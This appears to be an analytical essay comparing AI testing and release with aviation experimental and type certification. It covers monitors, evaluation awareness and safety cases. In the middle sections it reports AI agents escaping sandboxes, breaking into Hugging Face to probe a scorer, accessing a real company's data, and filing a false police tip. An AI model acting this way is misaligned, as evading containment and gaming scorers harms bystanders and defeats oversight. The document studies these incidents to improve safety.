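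Researchers can also use *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, or subtracts one, to strengthen or weaken a tendency. Anthropic has used it during tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this as a case in which a simple technique worked better than more complex ones. If a model behaves worse when this suspicion is weakened, some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Steering may disturb other parts of the model, so testers also need to measure how much behaviour changes when they add a pattern unrelated to tests.

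Anthropic's products already include monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that these tools were proving workable, although a complete account of a model's mechanisms had been hard to obtain, and that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer therefore shouldn't widen an agent's autonomy on the basis of their readings alone.

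Other monitors, commonly a second AI model, review an agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. This source of warning is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are declining, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

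Developers need to test any monitor as Lind tested the flutter methods, on a case where they already know the right answer. They can train a model to misbehave in a known way, gradually give it more opportunity to do so, and see whether the monitor responds before the misbehaviour does harm. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a deliberately planted fault may look different inside the model from one that arises by itself. Developers also have to avoid training the model to lower the monitor's reading, because this might make it more honest or might teach it to deceive without triggering the monitor.

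Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. If 10 runs in 100,000 are bad, it will flag 9 of them along with about 1,000 good runs, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Staff who review every alarm will be tempted to raise the threshold, as Gulfstream's engineers did with the stick shaker. They should first find out how many of those 9 bad runs the monitor would miss at the higher threshold.

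## Experimental certificates and who is exposed

A failure can come without warning, or people can misread the warning, as Gulfstream's engineers did, so flight testing also limits how many people a failure can hurt. Premise 4 is that AI developers can do the same, exposing only a few informed people until the evidence has been gathered. In the United States, aviation's main legal tool for this is the experimental certificate.

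### What an experimental certificate permits

An airliner in service has a standard airworthiness certificate, which requires it to match an approved design. The owner of an experimental aircraft instead names a purpose and may fly it only for that purpose.

eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* lists the purposes as the FAA amended them in July 2025. Four of them mainly serve manufacturers: research and development, flights to show that a design meets the rules, training the applicant's own crews, and market surveys, which include demonstrations for buyers. Others cover air shows, air racing and aircraft that people build at home.

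Applicants planning an experiment submit a short application that states the experiment's purpose, the expected time or number of flights, and the areas where the flights will take place. They usually include drawings or photographs of the aircraft from three sides. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can ask for anything else it needs "to safeguard the general public". The application rule has no similar provision for the crew, who know what they are flying and have agreed to fly it.

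Certificates for the four manufacturers' purposes last up to three years, and the holder can renew them. Before the amendments the limit was one year, so the FAA now has fewer occasions to review them. Certificates for air shows, racing and home-built aircraft have no end date unless the FAA has good cause to set one.

A manufacturer can take prospective buyers aboard early in flight testing. To get a market-survey certificate, it needs an inspection and maintenance programme and 50 hours of flying, or five hours if it has altered an already certified aircraft. The FAA may accept fewer hours. Fifty hours is a small fraction of the flying that Airbus needed to certify the A321XLR.

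### The test area and how an aircraft leaves it

The whole of eCFR's *Flight test areas* is one sentence, which forbids flight tests except over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The other operating limits are in section 91.319 of the federal aviation rules, which the flight-training company Angle of Attack reprints in *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*. An experimental aircraft must stay inside an area that the FAA assigns until someone has shown two things:

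- The pilot can control it throughout its normal range of speeds and in every manoeuvre it is going to perform.
- It has no hazardous operating characteristics or design features.

Test flights can establish whether an aircraft is controllable, because the owner can list the speeds and manoeuvres beforehand. Nobody can fly every condition in which a hazard might appear, so the conclusion that the aircraft has no hazards is a judgement based on the flights made so far.

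Restrictions continue outside the test area. The pilot must fly by day and in good visibility unless the FAA allows otherwise, and must tell air traffic control and everyone aboard that the aircraft is experimental. The FAA can also limit who may be aboard. Passengers who learn before takeoff that the aircraft is experimental can decline to fly, but people on the ground get no such notice, and their protection comes mainly from keeping the aircraft away from them.

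That protection is loosely defined. The rule forbids flights over densely populated areas and in congested airways without special permission, but the FAA has told an enquirer that it cannot give "discrete definitions" of such terms. The protection has also become easier to relax. The older text mentioned permission only for take-offs and landings, but since 24 July 2026 the FAA has had explicit power to let certain experimental aircraft fly over densely populated areas in every phase of flight, according to the FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*.

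The other firm limit is on paid flying. The owner of an experimental aircraft may not carry people or goods for payment in airline service or in several other kinds of commercial flying. The main exception is for certain flights that support space travel.

The certificate thus restricts exposure by purpose, place, people and time. It sets no ceiling on how likely the aircraft is to fail.

### Why a more dangerous aircraft can expose the public less

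The FAA requires more rigorous certification for operations that expose the public to more risk. *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), the rule that made the amendments, calls this principle the "safety continuum". The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) rates exposure to risk as very low or low for experimental aircraft, and as low or medium for small aircraft with type certificates. These ratings look backwards, because a flight in an untested design is surely more dangerous than one in a type-certificated aircraft.

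Counting people resolves the puzzle. In this invented example, an accident kills everyone aboard and nobody else:

| | Flights | Chance of a fatal accident per flight | People aboard | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype with a test crew | 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Fleet of a certified design | 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 150 | 15 |
| Fleet as risky as the prototype | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 15,000 |

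Each test flight is a thousand times as dangerous as a certified one, yet the test programme has by far the lowest expected toll. The last row shows the outcome that the restrictions prevent. Capping the number of flights and the number of people aboard keeps the toll low even if the engineers have badly underestimated the risk per flight.

The number of seats is a workable measure of exposure because nearly everyone an accident could kill is aboard the aircraft. It would be a poor one if a prototype could crash into a crowded stadium, so the rules about where prototypes may fly matter as much as those about passengers.

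### Experimental for life

Amateur-built aircraft fit poorly with the idea that experimental status is a temporary stage. The rules define them as aircraft whose major portion was built by people for their own education or recreation. Most builders must first fly 25 or 40 hours in an assigned test area, depending on the engine and propeller. The aircraft then leaves that area, but it keeps its experimental certificate for as long as it flies and never receives a type certificate.

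After the test period, the owner of a homebuilt aircraft can usually fly it over towns. *Are homebuilt aircraft allowed to operate over densely populated areas?*, from the Experimental Aircraft Association, a group for people who build and fly such aircraft, quotes the usual condition. Unless air traffic control directs otherwise, the pilot must stay high enough to make a safe emergency landing if the engine fails.

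Amateur-built experimental aircraft are more dangerous than factory-built ones. In a 2012 safety study, the NTSB found that they made up nearly 10 per cent of the US general aviation fleet but had about 21 per cent of its fatal accidents in 2011. Regulators tolerate this because the owner chose the risk, has to tell any passengers about it, and cannot sell them seats. Each finished aircraft needs its own certificate and test period, even if thousands of people build from the same kit.

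Software companies also keep products labeled as unfinished for long periods. OpenAI informed users that ChatGPT was experimental by launching it as a "research preview", but the label did not limit how many people could use it. In aviation, the warning comes with a ban on commercial service, which keeps the number of people exposed small even when an aircraft remains experimental permanently.

A hobbyist who modifies a model and runs it at home is a closer match for the amateur builder. The match holds while the model only answers its owner's questions, but weakens once the owner connects it to the internet and lets it act.

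### Provisional certificates and air taxis

A provisional certificate falls between an experimental certificate and full approval. Under eCFR's *Provisionally certificated civil aircraft*, the certificate's holder may train flight crews (including on simulated airline flights), demonstrate the aircraft to buyers, and test it in service. Ordinary airline flights need special permission. If the aircraft has to use an airport with approaches over populated areas, the operator must follow FAA-approved procedures.

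The rule also contains a strict stopping condition. If either the manufacturer or the FAA decides that safety requires a change to the aircraft's design or operation, nobody may fly it, even on demonstration flights, until the FAA has approved the completed change.

Electric air taxis put more strain on the system. They are small aircraft that take off vertically and are meant to carry a few people on short trips, many of them over cities. In June 2025 a presidential order created the eVTOL (electric vertical take-off and landing) Integration Pilot Program, in which companies join state and local governments to try out such aircraft, including some that have not finished type certification.

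An air taxi flying on an experimental certificate is still subject to the limits on purpose and payment. Its maker could demonstrate it to buyers under a market-survey certificate, but could not run a paid taxi service without an exemption. The pressure is to relax the restriction on location, because test flights that avoid dense areas provide little evidence about city service. The FAA's new power over flights over those areas could solve this problem for the manufacturer. But people living under the route would then depend, without having been asked, on how carefully the FAA had judged the evidence for that aircraft.

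### Who is inside an AI test

An AI developer can, in principle, copy all four of the certificate's restrictions. It can limit an agent to one kind of job, confine it to a sandbox, admit only invited users, and let their permission expire after three months unless renewed. The limited-access programmes of 2026 already restrict who gets access and for what purpose.

The people exposed fall into much the same groups as in aviation. Staff and contracted testers correspond to the crew. Customers correspond to passengers, and most have accepted terms of use, though few have read them. Bystanders have no dealings with the test, and include anyone who receives an agent's email or owns a website it visits.

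For a chatbot that only produces text, the number of users is a reasonable first measure of exposure, because bad advice reaches other people only if a user passes it on. An agent with an internet connection can affect bystanders directly, so the number of users may be unrelated to the number of people at risk.

The two conditions for leaving a test area translate fairly well to AI agents. The developer would have to show that people can stop or redirect the agent throughout its normal tasks, and that it has no hazardous tendencies, such as working around restrictions. During testing, however, a test aircraft stays in its area unless its pilot flies it out, whereas an agent can escape its sandbox without the testers knowing.

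### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in most cases, from each other. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no customers.

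*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, but the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

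Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, but it noticed the escape before OpenAI did. OpenAI's own alarm came three days after the disclosure, and its staff connected the two events on 20 July.

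OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran these tests, which were meant to find out what the models could do, without the safeguards it applies to products. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its existing monitors for models' reasoning, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

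Flight testers also remove protections on purpose, for example when they fly faster than airline pilots are allowed to, but they do it over empty water with a trained crew. OpenAI removed protections for a similar reason, but the barrier between its test and the rest of the world had unknown holes. A prototype aircraft flies under tighter restrictions than a certified one, whereas OpenAI's least tested model had the weakest safeguards.

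Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This is an encouraging sign about the models' training, but hundreds of other agents carried on, so a developer can't count on refusals to contain a test.

Afterwards OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began building stronger isolation for risky work. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools if the models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities.

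In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know what this meant. The most useful change may be that, for the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the flight tester's right to call an abort, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

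### Claude on real websites

Anthropic had a similar problem that summer. GovTech, which covers technology in government, describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional computer system. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left a connection open, and three models used it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data, continuing after it recognised that the system was real. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations noticed at the time.

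A faulty connection was only part of the cause. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was sometimes willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In these cases, the belief that everything was a test may have made the model more dangerous to real people, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test than in real use.

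The best-known case involved no hacking. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. In another incident, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

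CBS News reports that Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police had already marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time. They still objected to the delay and said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", a quotation that appears in the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

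The fault in Philadelphia was the choice of test area. Almost any randomly selected web page belongs to someone, and that person had not agreed to take part. No barrier failed, because anyone can use the form and the model had permission to be on the live web. An airworthiness inspector would immediately recognise the problem if a manufacturer asked to test a prototype over randomly selected addresses.

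Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The check blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent test records for escapes. It found mistakes in how sandboxes were set up, and models had used some of these mistakes. In the tests run with its own sandbox tools, it found no damage outside the sandboxes. Anthropic gave METR wide access to investigate the hacking incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

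In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is the closest AI equivalent to the rule about open water. But having only a simulated internet gives a model more clues that it is being tested, so the model's behaviour may be less informative. Flight testers don't face this trade-off, because air exerts the same forces over the ocean as over a city.

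### Grounding an aircraft and withdrawing a model

If exposure is too wide, someone must be able to reduce it. The FAA can suspend an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, and the owner must then surrender it on request. Aircraft are large, few and publicly registered, so it is hard to keep flying one in secret. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines even faster, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

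| | Aircraft | Model on the developer's machines | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop its use | The regulator or the operator | The developer | Each holder of a copy |
| How quickly | When aircraft in the air have landed | Within minutes or hours | Never for every copy |
| What remains afterwards | Damage already done | Messages sent, files changed and any stolen copies | Every downloaded copy |

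Withdrawing hosted access stops new actions but does not undo earlier ones. An agent may have sent a thousand emails or left programs running on other people's computers. Customers may also have built their own services around the model, so withdrawing it suddenly can cause harm. Grounding aircraft similarly strands passengers, but the FAA can expect the danger from an aircraft itself to end once it lands.

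Published weights can't be grounded the way an aircraft can, so the developer has to take any precautions before publication. It can, for example, leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data, but it can't add protection to copies that people have already downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it directly and frees users from depending on one company's decisions. But it also exposes everyone to the model's risks at once and can't be undone, so it can't be an early step in a staged release. A developer that follows the aviation method would publish the weights only after gathering evidence from the earlier stages.

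A company that withdraws a model protects people only from that model. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon, and people would still be exposed to those.

### The developer's own company as a test area

Developers commonly let their own staff use a new model before anyone else. Staff resemble a test crew in some ways. There are relatively few of them, they know the model is unfinished, and they can report problems directly to its builders. If an agent ruins an afternoon's work, the company itself bears the loss.

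But most of them are not a crew in the flight-test sense. A test pilot has trained to recognise trouble and has a card listing the readings at which to stop, while an employee who gives an agent a routine coding job is thinking about the job. Refusing a tool that one's employer expects everyone to use is also harder than turning down a seat on a demonstration flight.

The location is a bigger difficulty. Testing an agent inside its developer's network is like flying a prototype low over the factory that builds it, because the network contains the weights of the developer's models, the code that trains them and the credentials that protect both. In July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or products, but an agent with that kind of access might be able to copy a model's weights out of the company, and then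 nobody could withdraw them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI believes the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents before July. For Astra-class models, which may be able to do critical damage in cyberattacks, it now requires monitoring whenever a model has tools, both inside and outside the company.

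A civil prototype needs an experimental certificate before its first flight, years before any customer boards it. OpenAI's strongest safeguards began only at release. To meet premise 4, a developer would have to limit what an agent can reach before staff first let it use tools, because the July model was never released.

### The case for exposing many people early

Defenders of wide early access can reply that aircraft are the wrong comparison because most AI errors so far have done limited harm. A wrong answer usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time. The Philadelphia tip was marked as spam, and even the attack on Hugging Face left its public models intact, as far as the company could tell. A single airliner failure can kill hundreds of people. If each AI failure does that much less harm, many more people can be exposed to such failures before the total harm becomes comparable.

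Aviation rules partly support this. Under the safety continuum, small aircraft with few people aboard must meet lighter requirements than airliners, and an amateur can take a passenger over a town after a few weeks of testing. It would make no sense to require the caution of an airliner programme for an AI model that suggests recipes.

Wide exposure also reveals rare faults. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one task out of ten million. If a thousand testers each gave it 20 tasks a day, they would wait 500 days, on average, for a single case. If the public gave it 100 million tasks a day, there would be an average of ten cases a day. The defender of wide release concludes that no small trial could have found the fault. A critic can argue from the same numbers that wide release found it by harming ten people a day, and would prefer to make the harmful action impossible.

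The defender's argument also assumes that someone notices the harm. Users complain when a chatbot flatters them because they see the result. A bystander may not know that an agent was involved, and the developer may not know that anyone outside the conversation was affected. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did in its hacking exercises, but it still missed the intrusions when they happened.

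Past harm is also a weak guide to future harm when abilities change quickly. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for a way to satisfy a scorer. Agents with the same access and a destructive aim could have done far more damage, so the mild outcome depended partly on their aim. The invented table of flights keeps the chance of an accident constant within each row, but a new version of an AI system can change both the chance of failure and the harm a failure does.

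Early access for many people is easiest to defend when the worst harm a model can do is small and the person harmed can see what happened. A system that drafts text for its user's approval often meets that standard. An agent that can write to any website or search the internet for unprotected systems fails it even with one user. Its developer would do better to limit how many outsiders it can reach than how many customers it has.

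In 2025, the FAA relied on 20 years of safety data when it widened the privileges of light-sport aircraft, a class of small recreational aircraft. By comparison, AI agents that can break into other companies' systems without being instructed to do so have a record of a few months.

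## Type certification, and why test flights alone cannot earn it

An experimental certificate limits the risk to the public mainly by keeping people away from the aircraft. A type certificate ends that protection. Once the regulator has approved a design, the manufacturer can build hundreds of copies, and airlines can fill them with passengers who know nothing about the test programme. Premise 5 is that this final permission rests on evidence that an independent authority has judged.

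### Finding compliance, rule by rule

During envelope expansion, a test team decides whether the next test point is safe to fly. At certification, the regulator decides whether the design meets its certification basis, the set of rules chosen for it years earlier. The regulator, or someone it has authorised, makes a separate finding of compliance for each rule.

Many of these findings need no flying, including some that no crew could safely collect in the air. The maker of a large airliner must show that a full load of people can get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. The engine maker breaks off a fan blade at full speed to show that the casing contains the debris. The tail must survive hitting an eight-pound bird at cruising speed.

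Even when a design meets every rule on the list, the FAA must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design with an unforeseen danger that the rules do not cover.

Before the official flight tests, the manufacturer must show that the structure meets the rules, finish the necessary ground tests and hand over the results of its own flights. It must also show that the test aircraft matches the design on paper, because otherwise the results would apply only to that one aircraft. The FAA then issues the type inspection authorization, which, as The Air Current explains, confirms that parts of the design are ready for tests that count toward certification.

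### The Boeing 777-9

The Boeing 777-9, a large twin-engine airliner, shows how long an aircraft can fly before it reaches this stage. It first flew in January 2020, and Boeing had hoped to deliver it that year. In December 2020, a test aircraft pitched without a command from its pilots. In a May 2021 letter that the Seattle Times later published, the FAA told Boeing that the aircraft was not ready for a type inspection authorization. The agency wanted a full explanation of the pitching and thought the design data were too immature.

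Boeing received its first authorization in July 2024, four and a half years after the first flight, and began certification flights with FAA staff aboard, as Kuwait Times (2024) reported. The FAA normally grants an authorization in one step. According to AIN's *FAA Clears Boeing to Start TIA Phase 4B Testing on 777X Airliner*, the FAA divided this one into stages because it had increased its scrutiny of Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

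There are five phases. Boeing received approval for phase 3, the largest block of tests, in November 2025. The FAA approved phase 4A on 17 March 2026 and phase 4B in early June. Phase 4B covers avionics, stability and control, and how crews work with the aircraft. Aviation Week's *Boeing Commercial CEO* (2026) describes FAA staff taking part in these tests and checking the crew's checklists and procedures for abnormal situations.

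Approval of each phase means that another group of systems is ready for official testing. The phases are not steps to higher speeds or loads. The Air Current reports that Boeing can run several at once on different aircraft and start a phase before finishing the previous one.

Testing for extended operations, or ETOPS, comes near the end. ETOPS approval allows a twin-engine aircraft to fly routes far from any airport where it could land if an engine failed. Aviation Week calls this testing phase 5, while The Air Current places it after a small fifth phase, alongside flights that check whether the systems work reliably. The reliability flights require an aircraft built as customers will receive it.

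On 27 October 2026 Boeing was still flying certification tests and expected a first delivery in 2027, according to Airways' *Boeing Reports US$697m Q3 Commercial Operating Loss as Group Generates Cash*. No one had reported the last authorization. In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* said that certification was heading for yet another delay and that Boeing, the FAA and the engine maker were not discussing it.

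The reported causes are a mixture of engineering and paperwork:

- In August 2024 inspectors found cracks in thrust links, which carry the push of the engines to the airframe. Boeing grounded the test fleet for several months and redesigned the parts.
- In late 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and blamed the volume of documents it needed before each phase. It took a charge of $4.9 billion.
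- In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive announced further delays because the GE9X engines were awaiting approval, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, a report on the German site airliners.de.

The engine maker, GE Aerospace, was more optimistic that month. An engine seal had proved less durable than expected, and GE had redesigned it. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that GE's finance chief was confident the aircraft would still enter service in 2027. Boeing could continue its certification tests with the old seal while the FAA considered the new one.

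The German broadcaster DW puts Boeing's charges from the delays at $15 billion. A regulator that can hold back a major exporter at that cost has real power over the outcome. But the length of the delay is poor evidence of how safe the aircraft is, because some of it came from slow paperwork and the FAA chose to scrutinize Boeing more closely than it once did.

### What 300 hours can show

US rules require function and reliability flights, which check whether an aircraft and its equipment work reliably. These must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a turbine engine of a type that no certified aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The 777-9's engine, the GE9X, is new, so the 300-hour minimum applies. The airline's 100 hours of proving flights are additional.

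These numbers are small compared with the safety that regulators expect. The usual target for each failure that could destroy an airliner is an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. EASA's guidance explains this figure. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

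Suppose a failure happens at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of flying T hours without seeing it is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3, so after T clean hours an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that:

λ < 3/T

| Hours flown without a failure | Rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Time for ten aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 hours or worse | 30 hours |
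| 1,450 (about the A321XLR's test programme) | 1 in 480 hours or worse | 6 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million hours or worse | 34 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours or worse | 34,000 years |

Three hundred hours without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure every few hundred hours. A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the last row to about 54,000 years.

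The 300 hours are good at finding common faults, such as equipment that works alone but not with the equipment around it, but they were never meant to prove safety statistically. The cracked thrust links were discovered after the 777-9 fleet had flown for several years. A fault that appears once in a billion hours will almost certainly not appear during any test programme.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this reasoning to the software that flies an aircraft. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that even 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take an average of about 114 years to produce the first failure. They also rejected extrapolating from the decline in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, because the last bugs take too long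 to appear and each repair produces a slightly different program.

In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much someone with almost no prior opinion of a system should trust it after it has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours is:

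t / (t + s)

Judging by the test hours alone, an airliner that has flown 300 hours without a failure has a 300/310, or 97 per cent, chance of surviving its next ten-hour flight and a one-half chance of surviving another 300 hours. Few people would board an airliner with a 3 per cent chance of failing on its next flight. People who trust a new airliner after 300 hours must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed about it beforehand, and Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify beliefs that strong.

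### What fills the gap

Part of the answer is to test components, which have much higher failure rates that are therefore much easier to measure. If a pump is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours, its maker needs 30,000 hours of testing without a failure to show that it meets that limit. Ten pumps running continuously on test rigs can supply those hours in about four months.

Engineers then combine the parts so that no single failure is catastrophic, which the rules also require. Suppose an aircraft has three flight control channels, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and any one of them can fly the aircraft. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion, which engineers can calculate without flying three billion hours.

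The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. If one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, such as a flood in the compartment they share, the chance of losing all three rises to one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the target. Certification engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes, and they separate wiring, power supplies and computers to remove them.

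Software is harder to protect this way because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. A manufacturer can hire separate teams to write different programs for the same job, but those programs may still fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this remedy in 1986 by running 27 programs, written independently to one specification, on a million test cases each. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli added that verifying independence at very low failure rates would require the same impossible amount of testing.

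Regulators therefore ask manufacturers for design assurance, which is evidence of how people wrote and checked the flight software, rather than for a failure probability. Under DO-178C, the industry's main standard, developers of the most critical software must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must also show that their tests exercise each condition in each decision in the program, and people other than those who did the work must do much of the checking.

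Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good practice of this kind could justify a figure like one in a billion, because no one had measured how much a careful process lowers the failure rate. Their criticism still applies. Service history has provided most of the reassurance since then. Airliners with computer-run flight controls have carried passengers since 1988, and new designs reuse much that earlier fleets have tried for millions of hours. Regulators have the least evidence of this kind for something really new, which is where they need it most.

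### When the manufacturer checks itself

The regulator also does much less of the judging than premise 5 suggests. The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to make many findings on its behalf. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA was delegating up to 95 per cent of certification work. A House committee later obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the company's authorised representatives reported undue pressure.

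A manufacturer can pressure the employees who make findings on the FAA's behalf by slowing their careers, without ordering a false finding. This is a serious objection to treating aviation as a model of independent approval. After the MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over who these employees are, limited what the agency may delegate on critical systems and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the employees' work.

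The FAA has since kept more of the work for itself. Before approving the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it performed or directly reviewed "significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts, according to Xinhua's *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 after nearly decade-long review* (2026). That phrase does not specify how much Boeing's staff did. Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification* reports that Boeing has also ordered a review of its certification processes.

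Delegation is defensible because the people who designed a system usually understand it best, and a regulator that leaves routine findings to them can spend its time on whatever is new or dangerous. But it is tolerable only while the regulator can still inspect the work and refuse the certificate. The regulator can also withdraw the authority it has delegated. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but only after an eight-month safety review. That authority covers individual aircraft leaving the factory, not the approval of designs.

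### Who would judge an AI system

AI has outside examiners but no equivalent of type certification. AISI tests some models before release, and METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but both depend on developers for access and neither can stop a release. The developer decides when its own evidence is good enough. A certifying authority would also need agreed standards to judge against, and AI has few that define a passing result.

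In 2025, Microsoft commissioned studies of how eight other industries test their products, to use as guidance. Paul Alp, an aviation lawyer at Jenner & Block, wrote the one on civil aviation. He describes testing as one part of a longer process that runs from design approval to factory approval and oversight in service. In its summary of the series, Microsoft counts aviation among the fields with strict testing before release, and says such systems give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from lighter rules, but the history of the 777-9 supports its points about cost and speed.

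*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes something closer to a type certificate. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs the agent at the first level, a collaborator at the second, and a consultant at the third. At the fourth, the user only approves certain actions, and at the fifth, the user only observes but can switch the agent off. A third party would examine the developer's evidence and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may run in a given environment.

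They suggest finding that level by testing how little help an agent needs to reach a required score. If the pass mark is 95 per cent, and a coding agent scores 96 when a person approves its risky actions but 88 when a person only watches, it would get a certificate for the fourth level. The examiner would then have a definite finding to make, much as under an aviation rule.

However, the proposal has the same problem as the 300 hours. A few hundred tasks are enough to distinguish 88 from 96 per cent, but they provide almost no information about a disaster that happens once in a million. A certificate for the fourth level would therefore be sound evidence that the agent is useful at that level but only weak evidence that it is safe.

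Developers can try to support the second judgement with other evidence by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in Britain's nuclear, rail and defence industries have written safety cases for decades. The developer states a top claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches tests, calculations or expert opinion to each, so that a critic can see which parts the rest of the argument depends on.

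Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the main arguments for advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe
- controls around it would prevent one
- it is trustworthy and would not cause one even if it could
- other, credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The argument from inability is the simplest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. Once a model can break into real companies, its developer can no longer argue that it is incapable of cyberattacks. The developer has to rely on controls, which the agents of July 2026 got through, or on the model's trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is hard to establish when the model may recognise a test. If the developer relies on AI advisers, the same questions apply to the advisers.

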